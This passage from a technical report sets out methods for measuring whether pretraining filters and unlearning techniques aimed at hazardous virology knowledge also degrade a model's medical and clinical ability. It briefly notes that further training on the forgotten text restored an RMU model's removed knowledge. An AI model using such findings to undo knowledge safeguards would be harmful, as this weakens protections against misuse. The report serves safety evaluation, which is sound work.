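Several newer methods are designed to act on a narrower part of the model. Some use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features match recognisable concepts. Farrell and colleagues proposed a procedure in 2024 in which the developer looks for features that fire often on the forget papers and rarely on the retain papers, then sets them to a negative value whenever they fire.

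Farrell and colleagues found that RMU still did better. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) changes the procedure and reports better retention of safe knowledge. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) presents a method that intervenes only when an input looks related to the forget set, and reports that it scored lower on WMDP than the methods it was compared with.

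These methods could do little damage on unrelated text and still make a model less useful to a clinician. A feature that fires on coronavirus papers will probably also fire on a coronavirus patient's notes. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing sparse autoencoders, uses Wikitext as the retain text for deciding which features are harmless. A feature for antiviral drugs would fire rarely on Wikipedia articles and often on virology papers, so it could easily be selected for suppression.

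Newer work that doesn't use sparse autoencoders has mostly kept the usual measures. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) calls MMLU a "sanity check" for usefulness, and *ICCU* (2026), which gives the model rules for refusing, pools all 57 MMLU subjects. The main exception is *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026), which lets the developer choose a domain to keep, such as medicine, and then tests the model on it.

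| Work | How it measured retained ability | Could this reveal a clinical loss? |
|---|---|---|
| *SAEBench* | MMLU subjects unrelated to biology, such as US history, geography and human aging | No |
| *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* | Similar MMLU subjects, plus MT-Bench for fluency | Hardly |
| *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* | MMLU average | Only a very large one |
| *ICCU* | MMLU, all subjects pooled | Only a very large one |
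| *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* | MMLU average, with a focus on related topics | Partly |
| *Exclusive Unlearning* | Medical benchmarks and free-text medical answers | Yes, if it is broad |

In MT-Bench, a language model scores another model's multi-turn conversations. The score can show that a model still writes fluently in general, but not whether it still does when a user mentions a virus. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score only from 7.33 to 7.10.

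High retention scores in the sparse autoencoder work also partly reflect how settings were selected. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* reports retaining 99.34% of the original MMLU accuracy, but that figure comes from the setting with the lowest WMDP score among those that kept at least 99%. *SAEBench* applies a similar cut-off. The more informative result is how far the WMDP score fell while retention stayed above the cut-off, and retention was measured on subjects where hardly anyone would expect damage.

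*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that Farrell and colleagues used only the WMDP-Bio questions that a model got right in all 24 possible orders of the options. That left 172 of the 1,273 questions for one small model and 522 for another. This removes lucky guesses, but the original model then starts at 100%, so the forgetting scores can't be compared directly with scores on the full test.

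*Exclusive Unlearning* tested models on two sets of medical questions, one from a source outside the retention training, and used a language model to grade their free-text answers. The unlearned models did about as well as models simply trained on the medical text to be kept. This suggests that developers can protect much of a model's medical knowledge if they name medicine in advance as something to keep. But the published comparison covers medicine as a whole, so it could hide a loss in infectious disease.

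### Telling missing knowledge from disrupted output

A filtered model and an unlearned model could get the same score on questions about hepatitis B for different reasons. The filtered model may never have learned the treatment, which a hospital could fix by supplying a guideline. The unlearned model may retain that information but produce nonsense when the virus's name appears in its input, so a guideline that repeats the name on every page might make its answers worse.

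Thaker and colleagues also ran the invented-author test on a model trained without the forgotten authors, which is equivalent to filtering. The model made up an answer about the author missing from its training data but correctly answered the question about the other author.

To tell the two problems apart, an evaluator can write clinical questions whose answers don't depend on an infection, then ask each one with and without a pathogen's name in the patient's history. The pregnant patient's question about ibuprofen would work well. A few questions about treating the infection itself, closed-book and open-book, complete the test:

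| Question | If knowledge is missing | If output is disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| No infection mentioned | Correct | Correct |
| Same question, pathogen named | Correct | Wrong, garbled or refused |
| How to treat the infection, closed-book | Fluent but often wrong | Wrong, garbled or refused |
| Same question, open-book | Mostly correct | Often still wrong |

The second row separates the two most clearly. The evaluator should run the same pairs on the original model or the unfiltered twin, since extra details can distract any model. If adding the pathogen's name lowers the original model's score from 80% to 79% and the unlearned model's from 78% to 55%, then unlearning accounts for 22 of the 23 points the unlearned model lost. A third version, with an unfamiliar but harmless word such as a rare mineral's name, would show whether the model reacts to the pathogen's name or to any unfamiliar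 term.

These patterns are predictions, and real models may show a mixture. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on an RMU model's activations and could barely recover the right answers, which suggests that RMU does more than superficially mask knowledge. But further training on the forget text restored performance on the cybersecurity questions, and Li and colleagues accept that RMU may obscure knowledge more than remove it. Glarou and Jaggi added RMU to a filtered model of about a billion parameters. Undoing the damage to its medical knowledge took only about one and a half times as much further training on medical papers as the filtered model needed without RMU.

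The paired questions are also worth running on a filtered model with circuit breaking, because such a model could both lack the facts and answer poorly when a question names a pathogen.

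## Setting up a fair comparison

To measure what a model loses through filtering, an evaluator compares it with an unfiltered model and keeps everything else the same, from the amount of training text to the program that parses the answers. Before seeing any scores, the evaluator also decides how large a loss would matter, because it is tempting afterwards to dismiss any loss as small.

### Choosing the pair

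Removing text leaves a gap in the corpus. If the filtered model simply trains on less text, it may become slightly worse at everything, and a drop in medical scores could come from the shorter training. The two models should therefore train on the same number of tokens, with the same design and settings. That still leaves the developer to decide what fills the gap, which changes what the comparison measures:

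| What replaces the removed text | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The filter plus less training |
| A second pass through some of the remaining text | The filter plus a little extra practice on everything else |
| New text on general subjects | The filter plus new knowledge in other fields |
| Harmless biology or medical text | The filter plus an attempt to repair its damage |

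All of these choices are acceptable, but the evaluator should record the source, amount and topics of the replacement text. Suppose a developer removes two billion tokens about infections and adds two billion tokens of general biology. The filtered model could then score higher than its unfiltered twin on college biology and still be worse at answering questions about treating hepatitis B. A developer who used the same filter without the replacement text might see losses in both areas.

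Comparing two companies' models can't replace comparing a matched pair. On the WMDP-Bio questions that models can't guess from the options, O'Brien and colleagues measured 43% accuracy for their own unfiltered model and 65% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is only slightly larger. That gap of about 21 points is more than twice the drop caused by their strong filter. Later training also changes scores. The chat version of OLMo 2 7B scored about 2 points lower than the base version on these questions, but about 2 points higher when the options were hidden.

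### The released models as a test bed

Few organisations can afford to train their own pair, but O'Brien and colleagues released theirs. The collection has 18 models, one unfiltered and 17 with filters or other safeguards, according to EleutherAI's *deep ignorance unfiltered*, the web page for the baseline model. Three of them apply the same kind of filter in both pretraining and annealing, so together with the unfiltered model they form a dose series:

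| Model | Filter in both stages | Pretraining documents removed | Annealing documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | 0% | 0% |
| Extra-weak | Blocklist, then classifier at 0.5 | 0.94% | 2.02% |
| Weak | Blocklist, then classifier at 0.0105 | Between 0.94% and 8.42% | 4.96% |
| Strong | Blocklist alone | 8.42% | 9.36% |

The name "weak filter" can refer to two different models. In the study's main results, it means a hybrid model that had only the blocklist in pretraining, so that model doesn't belong in this series. The weak model in the table is the end-to-end one, which has "e2e-weak-filter" in its file name.

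If the filter causes a loss, the loss should grow as the filtering gets stricter. Suppose that, compared with the unfiltered model, the three filtered models, from least to most filtered, lose 2, 6 and 11 points on hepatitis B, and 1, −1 and 1 on heart disease. The hepatitis B pattern suggests that the filter caused the loss, but the order alone is weak evidence because three random numbers fall in ascending order one time in six. O'Brien and colleagues published no benchmark scores for the extra-weak model, so an evaluator will have to run it. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the usual two-model calculations to a series like this one.

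The release also includes 101 saved versions from pretraining and 11 from annealing, so an evaluator can see when a loss appears. If the filtered model falls behind on flu surveillance only during annealing, the developer could try a less strict filter at that stage. O'Brien and colleagues also released both corpora unfiltered. An outsider who writes a blocklist by the published method can therefore run it on the same documents the researchers filtered.

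These models are also seriously limited as stand-ins for anything a hospital would use. They have 6.9 billion parameters, no instruction tuning (the training that turns a model into an assistant) and an MMLU score of about 45%. They trained on passages of 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 English words. As with any small model, finding no loss on uncommon infections would be weak evidence about larger models.

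### Training both models the same way afterwards

An evaluator who wants free-text answers has to instruction-tune the models, and should train each one on the same examples for the same number of steps. Rathi and Radford did this with smol-smoltalk, an existing collection of conversations.

Later training can change scores more than the filter does. When O'Brien and colleagues trained two of their models further on multiple-choice questions, MMLU fell by 2.1 points for the unfiltered model and 3.2 points for the hybrid one, while LAMBADA, which tests predicting a passage's last word, rose by 9.7 and 7.6 points. The strong filter had lowered MMLU by only 1.7 points. An evaluator who tuned only the filtered model or only the unfiltered one could easily mistake the effect of tuning for the effect of filtering.

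The practice also widened the MMLU gap between the two models from 1.0 to 2.0 points. The increase may be noise, but it is a reason to test the models in the form users will get.

The tuning data also needs checking, because medical conversations in it could teach the filtered model some of what filtering removed. O'Brien and colleagues ran their blocklist over the extra practice questions for this reason. An evaluator should use the tuning data the developer plans to use for release or, if that is unknown, data without medical content.

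All the models must also be scored the same way. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, changed only the rule for extracting a final answer from a model's output on a mathematics test, and accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. O'Brien and colleagues give two LAMBADA scores for their unfiltered model, 47.08% in one table and 51.87% in another, without explaining the difference. Running all the models with the same prompts and program is safer than taking one score from a published table.

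### A first check for weak models

Some models are too weak to answer a doctor's question in full, with or without filtering. The evaluator can still measure how well they predict medical text. Prediction loss is the average of how surprising each token was to the model:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \ln p(x_t \mid \text{preceding text})$$

Here *T* is the set of tokens to score, |*T*| is the number of tokens in it, and *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the unfiltered twin gives a drug's name a probability of 20% and the filtered model gives it 5%, the filtered model's loss on that token is higher by ln(0.20/0.05), or 1.39.

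The choice of documents and tokens matters a great deal:

1. Collect treatment guidelines and outbreak reports that came out after the developer gathered the corpus. The twin may have read an older guideline word for word, while the filter removed it from the other model's training data.
2. Collect guidelines on a subject the filter did not touch, such as heart disease, for comparison.
3. Mark the tokens that carry the content, such as drug names, doses and case definitions, and score only those. An average over every word can hide a severe loss.
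4. Compare the increase in loss on the two sets of documents.

Rathi and Radford similarly cleaned sets of papers on medicine, biology and unrelated subjects. They had a language model remove documents that were in the wrong set, and then removed individual tokens unrelated to the set's subject.

They treat prediction loss partly as a sanity check, because filtering directly affects how well a model predicts such text. Loss may also rise because the model is less familiar with the style of guidelines, even if it knows the facts. The check is most useful for finding which topics most need testing with proper questions.

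### Asking with and without a document

Both models should answer each question closed-book, and then again open-book, in a fresh session with a relevant document supplied. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well once they had the abstract, so retrieval may restore part of a loss. With invented scores, the calculation looks like this:

| | Closed-book | Open-book |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered twin | 70% | 86% |
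| Filtered model | 55% | 83% |
| Gap | 15 points | 3 points |

The document has closed 12 of the 15 points, or 80% of the gap. That figure is informative only if the open-book questions are hard enough. If both models scored 99%, the gap would vanish because the test was too easy. Some questions should therefore require the model to combine two passages or work out a dose from a table.

The Deep Ignorance models were trained on short passages, so the evaluator has to cut a long guideline down to an excerpt and should give both models the same one. Choosing the excerpt does part of the doctor's work, though, so for models that can search, a third version of the test should supply a whole collection of guidelines and let the model find the right page. The evaluator should report results from that version separately, because a hospital can fix poor searching and poor reading in different ways.

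It also helps to repeat a few questions with an unrelated document of the same length. If the filtered model gets worse and its unfiltered twin does not, long prompts are part of the problem.

### Sorting answers into four outcomes

Suppose a doctor asks a model how to adjust the dose of entecavir, a hepatitis B drug, for a patient with failing kidneys. The model might give the correct reduced dose, or the usual dose, which is too high for this patient. It might also refuse to discuss prescribing, or answer "I don't know" and suggest checking the drug's label. Only the reduced dose is correct, but giving the usual dose is much more dangerous than refusing or answering "I don't know".

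A test that counts only correct answers treats all the other replies alike. In this invented example, each model answers 100 questions:

| | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Admitted ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered twin | 70 | 24 | 2 | 4 |
| Filtered model A | 55 | 39 | 2 | 4 |
| Filtered model B | 55 | 21 | 4 | 20 |

Both filtered models gave 15 fewer correct answers than the twin. Model A gave wrong answers instead, while model B mostly answered "I don't know" and made slightly fewer errors than the twin. A hospital could fill model B's gaps by giving it guidelines, but staff using model A would have no warning of when to look something up.

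Graders need rules for unclear cases, such as those O'Brien and colleagues wrote for a separate experiment on harmful requests. A language model first checked whether each reply was a refusal, then rated its correctness and specificity, each from 1 to 5. A reply that answered a different, useless question counted as a refusal, and disclaimers did not affect the ratings.

Those rules have no category for "I don't know" answers, so a medical evaluator has to add one. If a reply expresses uncertainty but then names a dose, the evaluator should mark it correct or wrong based on the dose, because a busy reader may act on that dose. The evaluator can mark garbled text as wrong and flag it to track how often it occurs.

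### Control items

Even a well-matched pair may differ for reasons unrelated to the missing text on infections, and control items can reveal this. Suppose the evaluator uses cardiology as the control and gets these scores:

| | Infectious disease | Cardiology |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered twin | 72% | 70% |
| Filtered model | 60% | 67% |
| Loss | 12 points | 3 points |

The difference-in-differences estimate subtracts one loss from the other:

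$$(72 - 60) - (70 - 67) = 9 \text{ points}$$

Of the 12 points lost on infectious disease, about 3 probably come from something general, such as an unlucky training run, and the other 9 are specific to the subject. A doctor using the model is affected by the whole loss, so the 12-point figure is the one to use when deciding whether the model is good enough. The 9-point figure is better evidence of what the filter did.

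The estimate assumes that whatever lowered the cardiology score would have lowered the infectious-disease score by the same amount. That is plausible only if the two sets of questions match in format and difficulty. To compare difficulty, the evaluator can ask doctors to rate the questions or test a third model on them. Choosing questions that the unfiltered twin answered correctly would be a mistake, because the twin got some of them right by luck and the filtered model would look worse just for lacking the same luck.

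The filter also has to have actually left the control topic untouched. O'Brien and colleagues' filter removed an article on lung transplant rejection, so an evaluator should check the removal log for articles on heart disease before using that topic as a control. Questions on endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining, don't belong in the control set.

The difference between two noisy losses is noisier than either loss alone. If each subject has 600 questions, and one model is right and the other wrong on a quarter of them, the 95% margin of error is about ±4 points for the infectious-disease loss and ±5.6 points for the difference-in-differences. The 9-point difference-in-differences could therefore be anywhere from about 3 to 15 points.

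*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) takes two further precautions that would suit a test of filtering. One is a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. If the unfiltered twin answers the questions twice and the analysis shows a loss between the two attempts, the analysis is faulty. The other is a positive control, a case with a known effect. Questions on reverse genetics could serve here, since the filter targets that subject. If the test detects no loss there, then detecting none in medicine is little evidence that the filter left medical knowledge intact.

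### Fixing the margin in advance

No finite test can prove that a filter caused no loss, but a test can show that the loss is smaller than some amount. The non-inferiority margin is the largest loss that evaluators decide, before testing, to accept.

Researchers have chosen margins in different ways. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses 2 points because its 2,000 test items were too few to detect a smaller difference, and it recommends a smaller margin where a wrong action would have serious consequences. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) uses 3 points, less than the smallest gain it measured from replacing a 3-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter one.

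A hospital should base its margin on the harm that extra mistakes cause, so neither basis would be suitable there. A margin of 3 points allows three more failures per 100 questions, or six more a day if staff ask 200 such questions daily. The hospital might accept that for background reading but insist on 1 point for drug doses, while a school might accept 5 points on draft lesson plans. On four-option questions, guessing hides part of the loss. A model that no longer knows 4% of the answers still guesses a quarter of them correctly, so its score falls by only 3 points.

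The study of coding models also shows why researchers have to set the margin before seeing the results. It tested whether one form of compression lost less than 3 points at several model sizes. The 3-billion-parameter model clearly passed, but the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models both had adjusted p-values of 0.051, just over the usual cut-off of 0.05. A researcher who chose the margin afterwards could have made it slightly larger so that all three passed.

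### How many questions the test needs

Both models answer the same questions, so the evaluator can compare them question by question. Miller (2024) recommends this paired analysis in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* because some questions are hard for both models, and pairing cancels that shared variation. Questions that both models get right or both get wrong add nothing to the difference between their scores, so the noise comes from questions that only one model gets right.

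Singh's formula for compressed models applies equally well to filtered ones:

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \times d}{m^2}$$

Here *n* is the number of questions, *d* is the share on which the models disagree, and *m* is the margin, with 3 points written as 0.03. The 1.645 limits to 5% the chance of passing a filter whose true loss equals the margin. The 0.842 gives a filter with no true loss an 80% chance of passing. If the models disagree on 25% of questions, ruling out a 3-point loss takes

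$$\frac{6.18 \times 0.25}{0.03^2} \approx 1{,}720 \text{ questions}$$

The table shows how the answer changes with the rate of disagreement. The last column gives the smallest loss that a test as short as MMLU's virology section could be expected to rule out:

| Models disagree on | Questions to rule out 3 points | Questions to rule out 5 points | Smallest loss 166 questions can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
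| 10% | 687 | 248 | 6.1 points |
| 14% | 962 | 347 | 7.2 points |
| 25% | 1,718 | 619 | 9.6 points |
| 40% | 2,748 | 990 | 12.2 points |

The 25% figure is a guess. Singh found that compressed models typically disagreed with their originals on 14% of MMLU questions, and on about 26% or more in a quarter of the comparisons. Filtered and unfiltered twins could well disagree more often, because they are trained separately, whereas a compressed model is a close copy. A pilot with 200 questions would estimate their disagreement rate to within about 6 points.

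These numbers assume that the filter does no harm. If it lowers scores by 1 point, only 2 points separate the true loss from the 3-point limit, and ruling out a 3-point loss takes about 3,860 questions. If the true loss is 3 points or more, adding questions will not make it possible to rule out a loss that large.

The 500-question plan based on removed documents could therefore rule out an overall loss of about 5.6 points, but its 120 questions on hepatitis B and HIV could rule out only a loss of about 11 points. An evaluator can't afford 1,720 questions on every topic, because one such set would cost about $95,000 at WMDP's rate of roughly $55 a question. It is more realistic to make one main claim for each job, with about 620 questions and a 5-point margin, and to treat single-topic results as leads to follow up.

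Miller describes two ways to get more precise scores from the same questions. For multiple choice, the evaluator can record the probability the model gives the right option, instead of marking its answer right or wrong. In his example, this removes two thirds of the variance in a model's score. For free text, the model can answer each question several times. In another of his examples, which has 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The extra answers are easy to generate, but experts have to grade them.

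### Questions that belong together

Clinical questions often come in groups. A benchmark might describe one patient with fever and ask for the likely cause, the right diagnostic test, the drug and the dose. A model that gets the cause wrong will probably get the rest wrong too, so the four answers provide less information than four answers about different patients.

The usual correction multiplies the required number of questions by 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ, where *k* is the number of questions per case and ρ is the correlation between results within a case. With four questions per case and a ρ of 0.3, the factor is 1.9. Ruling out a 5-point loss then takes about 1,180 questions on 294 patient cases, instead of 619 independent questions.

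If every case has the same number of questions, the evaluator can average the difference between the two models within each case and treat each average as one data point. Miller gives a formula for groups of different sizes. On a reading test with many questions per passage, he found that ignoring the grouping can make the uncertainty look three times smaller than it is. Rewordings of one question also form a group, as do its closed-book and open-book versions if the evaluator pools them.

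*evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that handles grouped questions and corrects for multiple comparisons. Its sample-size function calculates the number of questions needed to detect a difference, which is not the same as the number needed to rule one out. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives a non-inferiority test for two models on grouped data.

### Why "no significant drop" does not mean no drop

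Suppose filtering lowers a model's true accuracy in virology by 5 percentage points, and the developer compares the model with its unfiltered twin on MMLU's 166 virology questions. If the two models disagree on 25% of the questions, an ordinary significance test will miss the loss about three times in four, and the developer can then truthfully report no significant drop.

Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original and found none with a margin stated in advance. An identical score isn't enough to establish a match either. In 145 of the 1,707 comparisons Singh collected, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. A filtered model could likewise get ten more questions wrong on hepatitis B and ten more right on heart disease, leaving its overall score unchanged.

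A statistically significant drop can also be small enough to accept. *NOLLI* (2026) compared how well models solved puzzles in English and Korean, using an equivalence margin of 10 points. Four models showed significant differences, but none of the differences exceeded 4.8 points, so the models' scores in the two languages still counted as equivalent.

It is therefore more informative to report the loss with its 90% interval and compare the interval with the margin. For a margin of 3 points, with invented results:

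| Estimated loss | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | −1.5 to 2.5 | Any loss is acceptably small |
| 2.0 points | 1.2 to 2.8 | There is a loss, but it is acceptably small |
| 2.0 points | −2.5 to 6.5 | The test was too small to tell |
| 7.0 points | 5.0 to 9.0 | The loss is too large |

"No significant drop" would describe both the first row and the third, though only the first should reassure a hospital.

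### Variation between training runs

Adding questions reduces the noise from the choice of questions, but not the noise from training. Two models trained on the same corpus with different random starting points will not get exactly the same score. Suppose scores vary between such runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. The gap between one filtered model and one unfiltered model then has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so a difference of up to 2.8 points could easily arise even if the filter has no effect. A 3-point margin would be almost useless with a single pair, even with 10,000 questions. Averaging three runs of each model reduces the 2.8 points to about 1.6.

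Nobody has published that standard deviation for infectious-disease questions, and small random choices can affect results. When Singh changed only the random sample of text used to calibrate two compression methods, the method that scored higher changed in five of eight comparisons.

Repeating a full training run would take about 15,600 GPU-hours for each of O'Brien and colleagues' models, or five days on 128 graphics processors. Annealing is an eleventh of the training, so repeating that stage alone would take about 1,400 GPU-hours. The unfiltered model from the end of pretraining and the unfiltered annealing corpus are both public, so an outside group could repeat annealing several times with the documents in different orders. The spread in scores would probably underestimate the variation between full training runs, because it would leave out any variation from pretraining.

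An evaluator with one pair of models can still make a useful claim about those two, for example that the filtered model scores less than 5 points below its unfiltered twin on clinical questions. That may be all a hospital needs if it plans to use that filtered model. But a developer needs results from several training runs to claim that the filtering method is safe to use on the next model.

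## Clinical questions and infectious-disease cases

Once an evaluator has a matched pair of models and a margin, they need clinical questions to put to both models. Exam questions take the least work, because thousands already exist and a program can mark them. Patient conversations and cases that unfold in stages take far more work, because doctors have to decide what a good answer contains, but they are much closer to what a doctor would use the model for. It makes sense to run the exams first, then write cases for the topics where the exams or the removal log suggest a loss.

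### Three sets of exam questions

MedQA is the best-known set of clinical questions. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, took its 12,723 English questions from medical board exams. Many describe a patient in a paragraph and ask for the diagnosis or the right treatment. In 2020 the best automatic method answered 36.7% of them correctly. By April 2026 three models had scored above 96%, according to Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026), a public leaderboard. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, scored highest. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because so many score close to the maximum.

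MedMCQA is larger and its questions are shorter. Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2022) collected more than 194,000 questions for it, in 21 subjects, from Indian medical entrance exams. They average about 13 tokens, so many can test little more than a single fact, but they are still hard for strong models. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested fourteen models on 3,076 questions from four benchmarks and concluded that the best were clearly at expert level only on licensing-exam questions, and not on MedMCQA. The four leading models had overlapping confidence intervals on every benchmark, so a few hundred questions may be too few to distinguish a filtered model from its unfiltered twin.

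Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025) built *MedXpertQA* as a harder test. They started with 37,543 questions, some from 17 American specialty boards, and dropped any that one of their basic test models answered correctly four times out of four. Language models then reworded the remaining questions, and doctors checked them. The text half has 2,455 questions with ten options each, so guessing scores 10%. People preparing for licensing exams averaged 42.6% on this half.

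The best 2026 models have passed that mark. In *Sage-Med* (2026), GPT-6.2 Sol scored 61.3% on the text half and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 45.4%. The medical model presented in the paper scored only 31.1%, so there is no obvious sign that the team biased the comparison toward its own model.

Models may score high partly because they have seen the questions before. The data company Mercor tested several models on 200 held-out questions that extend MedXpertQA's image half. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 79.5% on the public questions and 64.7% on the held-out ones, while Opus 5 scored 79.8% and 64.1%. The lower scores may instead mean that the held-out questions are harder. But leaked questions are a particular problem in a test of filtering, because a blocklist will remove web pages that reprint exam questions about viruses. The unfiltered twin could then have seen answers that the filtered model had not,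 which would make the loss from filtering look larger than it is.

The best question set depends on how strong the models are. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on a large collection of medical tests. The average score was 78% on MedQA, 66% on MedMCQA and 24% on MedXpertQA. The smallest models scored about 15% on MedXpertQA, barely above guessing, so it would be uninformative for a weak research model. MedMCQA and MedQA suit such models better, provided the unfiltered twin scores well above 25%. For a frontier model, MedXpertQA is the only one of the three with much room for higher scores.

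### Extracting the questions about infection

Only a small part of each set concerns infection, and a score on the whole set dilutes any loss on those questions, as with MMLU. MedQA doesn't label its questions by specialty, so Yan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *What Does Neuro Mean to Cardio?*, added labels to questions from MedQA and MedMCQA. They asked GPT-3.5 to choose one of 55 specialties for each question, using five differently worded prompts, and kept a label if at least three of the five answers matched. A medical expert found that single prompts gave the right label 73% to 80% of the time, and voting raised that to at least 91%.

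Infectious disease accounts for about 9% of the 24,306 training questions in the 15 specialties that Yan and colleagues kept. Those specialties cover about 70% of the questions, so the share of the whole is nearer 6%. The table shows how many questions an evaluator would have under stricter and looser voting rules. The last column assumes, as before, that the two models disagree on a quarter of the questions:

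| Which questions | Accuracy of labels | Infectious-disease questions | Smallest loss they could rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set, 3 of 5 prompts agree | 90.8% | 2,161 | 2.7 points |
| Training set, 4 of 5 agree | 94.8% | 1,705 | 3.0 points |
| Training set, all 5 agree | 97.8% | 1,087 | 3.8 points |
| Test set, labelled by an expert | Not applicable | 102 | 12.3 points |

The accuracy figures cover all specialties together, and nobody has reported one for infection alone. The test set has the most reliable labels but is far too small. An evaluator can use the training questions instead, but only if neither model has trained on them, and developers often include exam questions in instruction tuning. Wrong labels have a limited effect on the measured loss. If 9% of the questions are actually about subjects the filter didn't touch, a 10-point loss would be measured as 9.1 points.

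*Mind the Gap* (2025) uses 145 of these labelled questions for each of six specialties, including infectious disease and cardiology. The infectious-disease questions are a convenient test set, with the cardiology questions as a control of equal size, but 145 questions are only enough to rule out a loss of about 10 points or more.

An infectious-disease label doesn't pick out quite the right questions either. A question about measles in a toddler may carry a paediatrics label, and a question about an infected toenail may have nothing to do with the text the filter removed. When Yan and colleagues let their program give a question several labels, it found only about half of the correct ones. The evaluator should therefore go through every specialty:

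1. Have a language model mark each question that someone could not answer without knowing about an infection, using several prompts and a vote.
2. Sort the marked questions by the topics in the removal log, so that hepatitis B and urinary infections get separate scores.
3. Ask two doctors to check the topic and the answer key, since exam answers go out of date as treatments change.
4. Put each question to both models several times with the options in a different order, and average the results.

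Warner and colleagues found that changing the order of the options tends to reduce smaller models' performance more, and that adding a fifth option did more harm to the performance of models that were less confident in their answers. A filtered model is probably less confident in its answers about infection, so one unlucky ordering could exaggerate its loss. Yan and colleagues used five orderings per question.

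They also found that further training on one specialty often didn't produce the best results in that specialty. Training on neurology questions, for example, gave the best cardiology scores. They suggest that most of the gain came from the model getting used to medical questions in general. So if a developer trains a filtered model on medical questions and its infectious-disease score rises, the model may still lack the facts that filtering removed.

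### HealthBench and its rubrics

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, does away with the options. The model reads a conversation about health and writes the next reply. Doctors have written a rubric for each conversation, a list of criteria that each describe something a reply should contain or should avoid. Each criterion carries a weight between −10 and +10. A second language model, the grader, reads the reply and decides criterion by criterion whether it meets the description. The score for one reply is

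$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{sum of the weights of all criteria met}}{\text{sum of the positive weights}}$$

Suppose a man writes that he has had a fever since coming home from Ghana. An invented rubric gives +7 for telling him to get a malaria test today, +3 for asking whether he took malaria tablets, and −6 for suggesting that he wait a few days. A reply that recommends a test today but adds that it would be fine to see how he feels at the weekend scores (7 − 6)/10, or 0.1. Without the negative mark it would score 0.7, which is far too high for advice that could kill him.

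*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used the rubrics to grade 3,474 of the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. The grading involved 41,180 criteria, with a median of twelve per summary. Doctors had written about 85% of the criteria, each for a single conversation, and the rest were consensus criteria that many conversations share. About 30% of all the criteria described something to avoid.

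The same study scored only the accuracy and completeness criteria. An evaluator of a filtered model should do this too, because a rubric may also give points for clear writing or a suitable tone, and those points would make a loss of medical knowledge look smaller.

### How far to trust the grader

OpenAI compared its grader, GPT-4.1, with doctors. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses the data from that comparison, which contains 60,896 judgments by 186 doctors on 34 consensus criteria. The grader's macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met", was 0.709. The doctors chose "met" 77% of the time, so a grader that always chose "met" would agree with them on 77% of judgments but have a macro F1 of only 0.44.

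A score of 0.709 is moderate, but the grader agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other. At least two doctors judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute only 2.4% of the variation in judgments to which doctor was grading, so replacing a few unusually strict or lenient doctors would hardly reduce the disagreement. They attribute 15.8% to which criterion was being judged and almost all the rest to the particular case.

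Clearer, more complete cases might reduce disagreement among doctors a little. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording. Real medical uncertainty had no such effect. Doctors may therefore disagree over a case because it leaves out the patient's kidney function or date of travel, which one more sentence could supply. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

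Random grading errors affect both models and add noise. It would be worse if the grader missed more mistakes by the filtered model than by its twin. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) studied a closely related problem by having another language model insert errors into HealthBench answers by OpenAI's o3 and comparing the rubric scores before and after. If no criterion mentions the changed fact, the score stays the same however dangerous the error is.

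Filtered models may well make this kind of mistake, because a model that lacks a fact often makes up a plausible one. The doctor who wrote the rubric could not have foreseen all of these errors, so an evaluator can add one criterion to every rubric, with a heavy negative weight, for any false statement that could change the patient's care, and give the grader a current guideline to check against. Doctors should also regrade a sample of each model's replies without knowing which model wrote them. If the grader misses 10% of the twin's serious errors and 30% of the filtered model's, its scores understate the loss from filtering.

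Warner and colleagues point out that HealthBench mostly covers conversations with patients. In 2026, OpenAI released a version for clinicians, HealthBench Professional. It draws on real chats between clinicians and models, and at least three doctors reviewed each example, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026). OpenAI claims that GPT-5.4 outperforms doctors on it even when the doctors have unlimited time and web access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 is also the recommended grader, so it may have favoured answers that resemble its own.

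Neither edition's overall score can show what a biology filter did. Borgohain and Mariathas used a language model to sort the conversations by specialty, and family medicine and internal medicine together made up about 41%. Conversations about infections will be scattered through both, so the evaluator has to find them with the same voting method used for exam questions.

### Tropical and endemic disease

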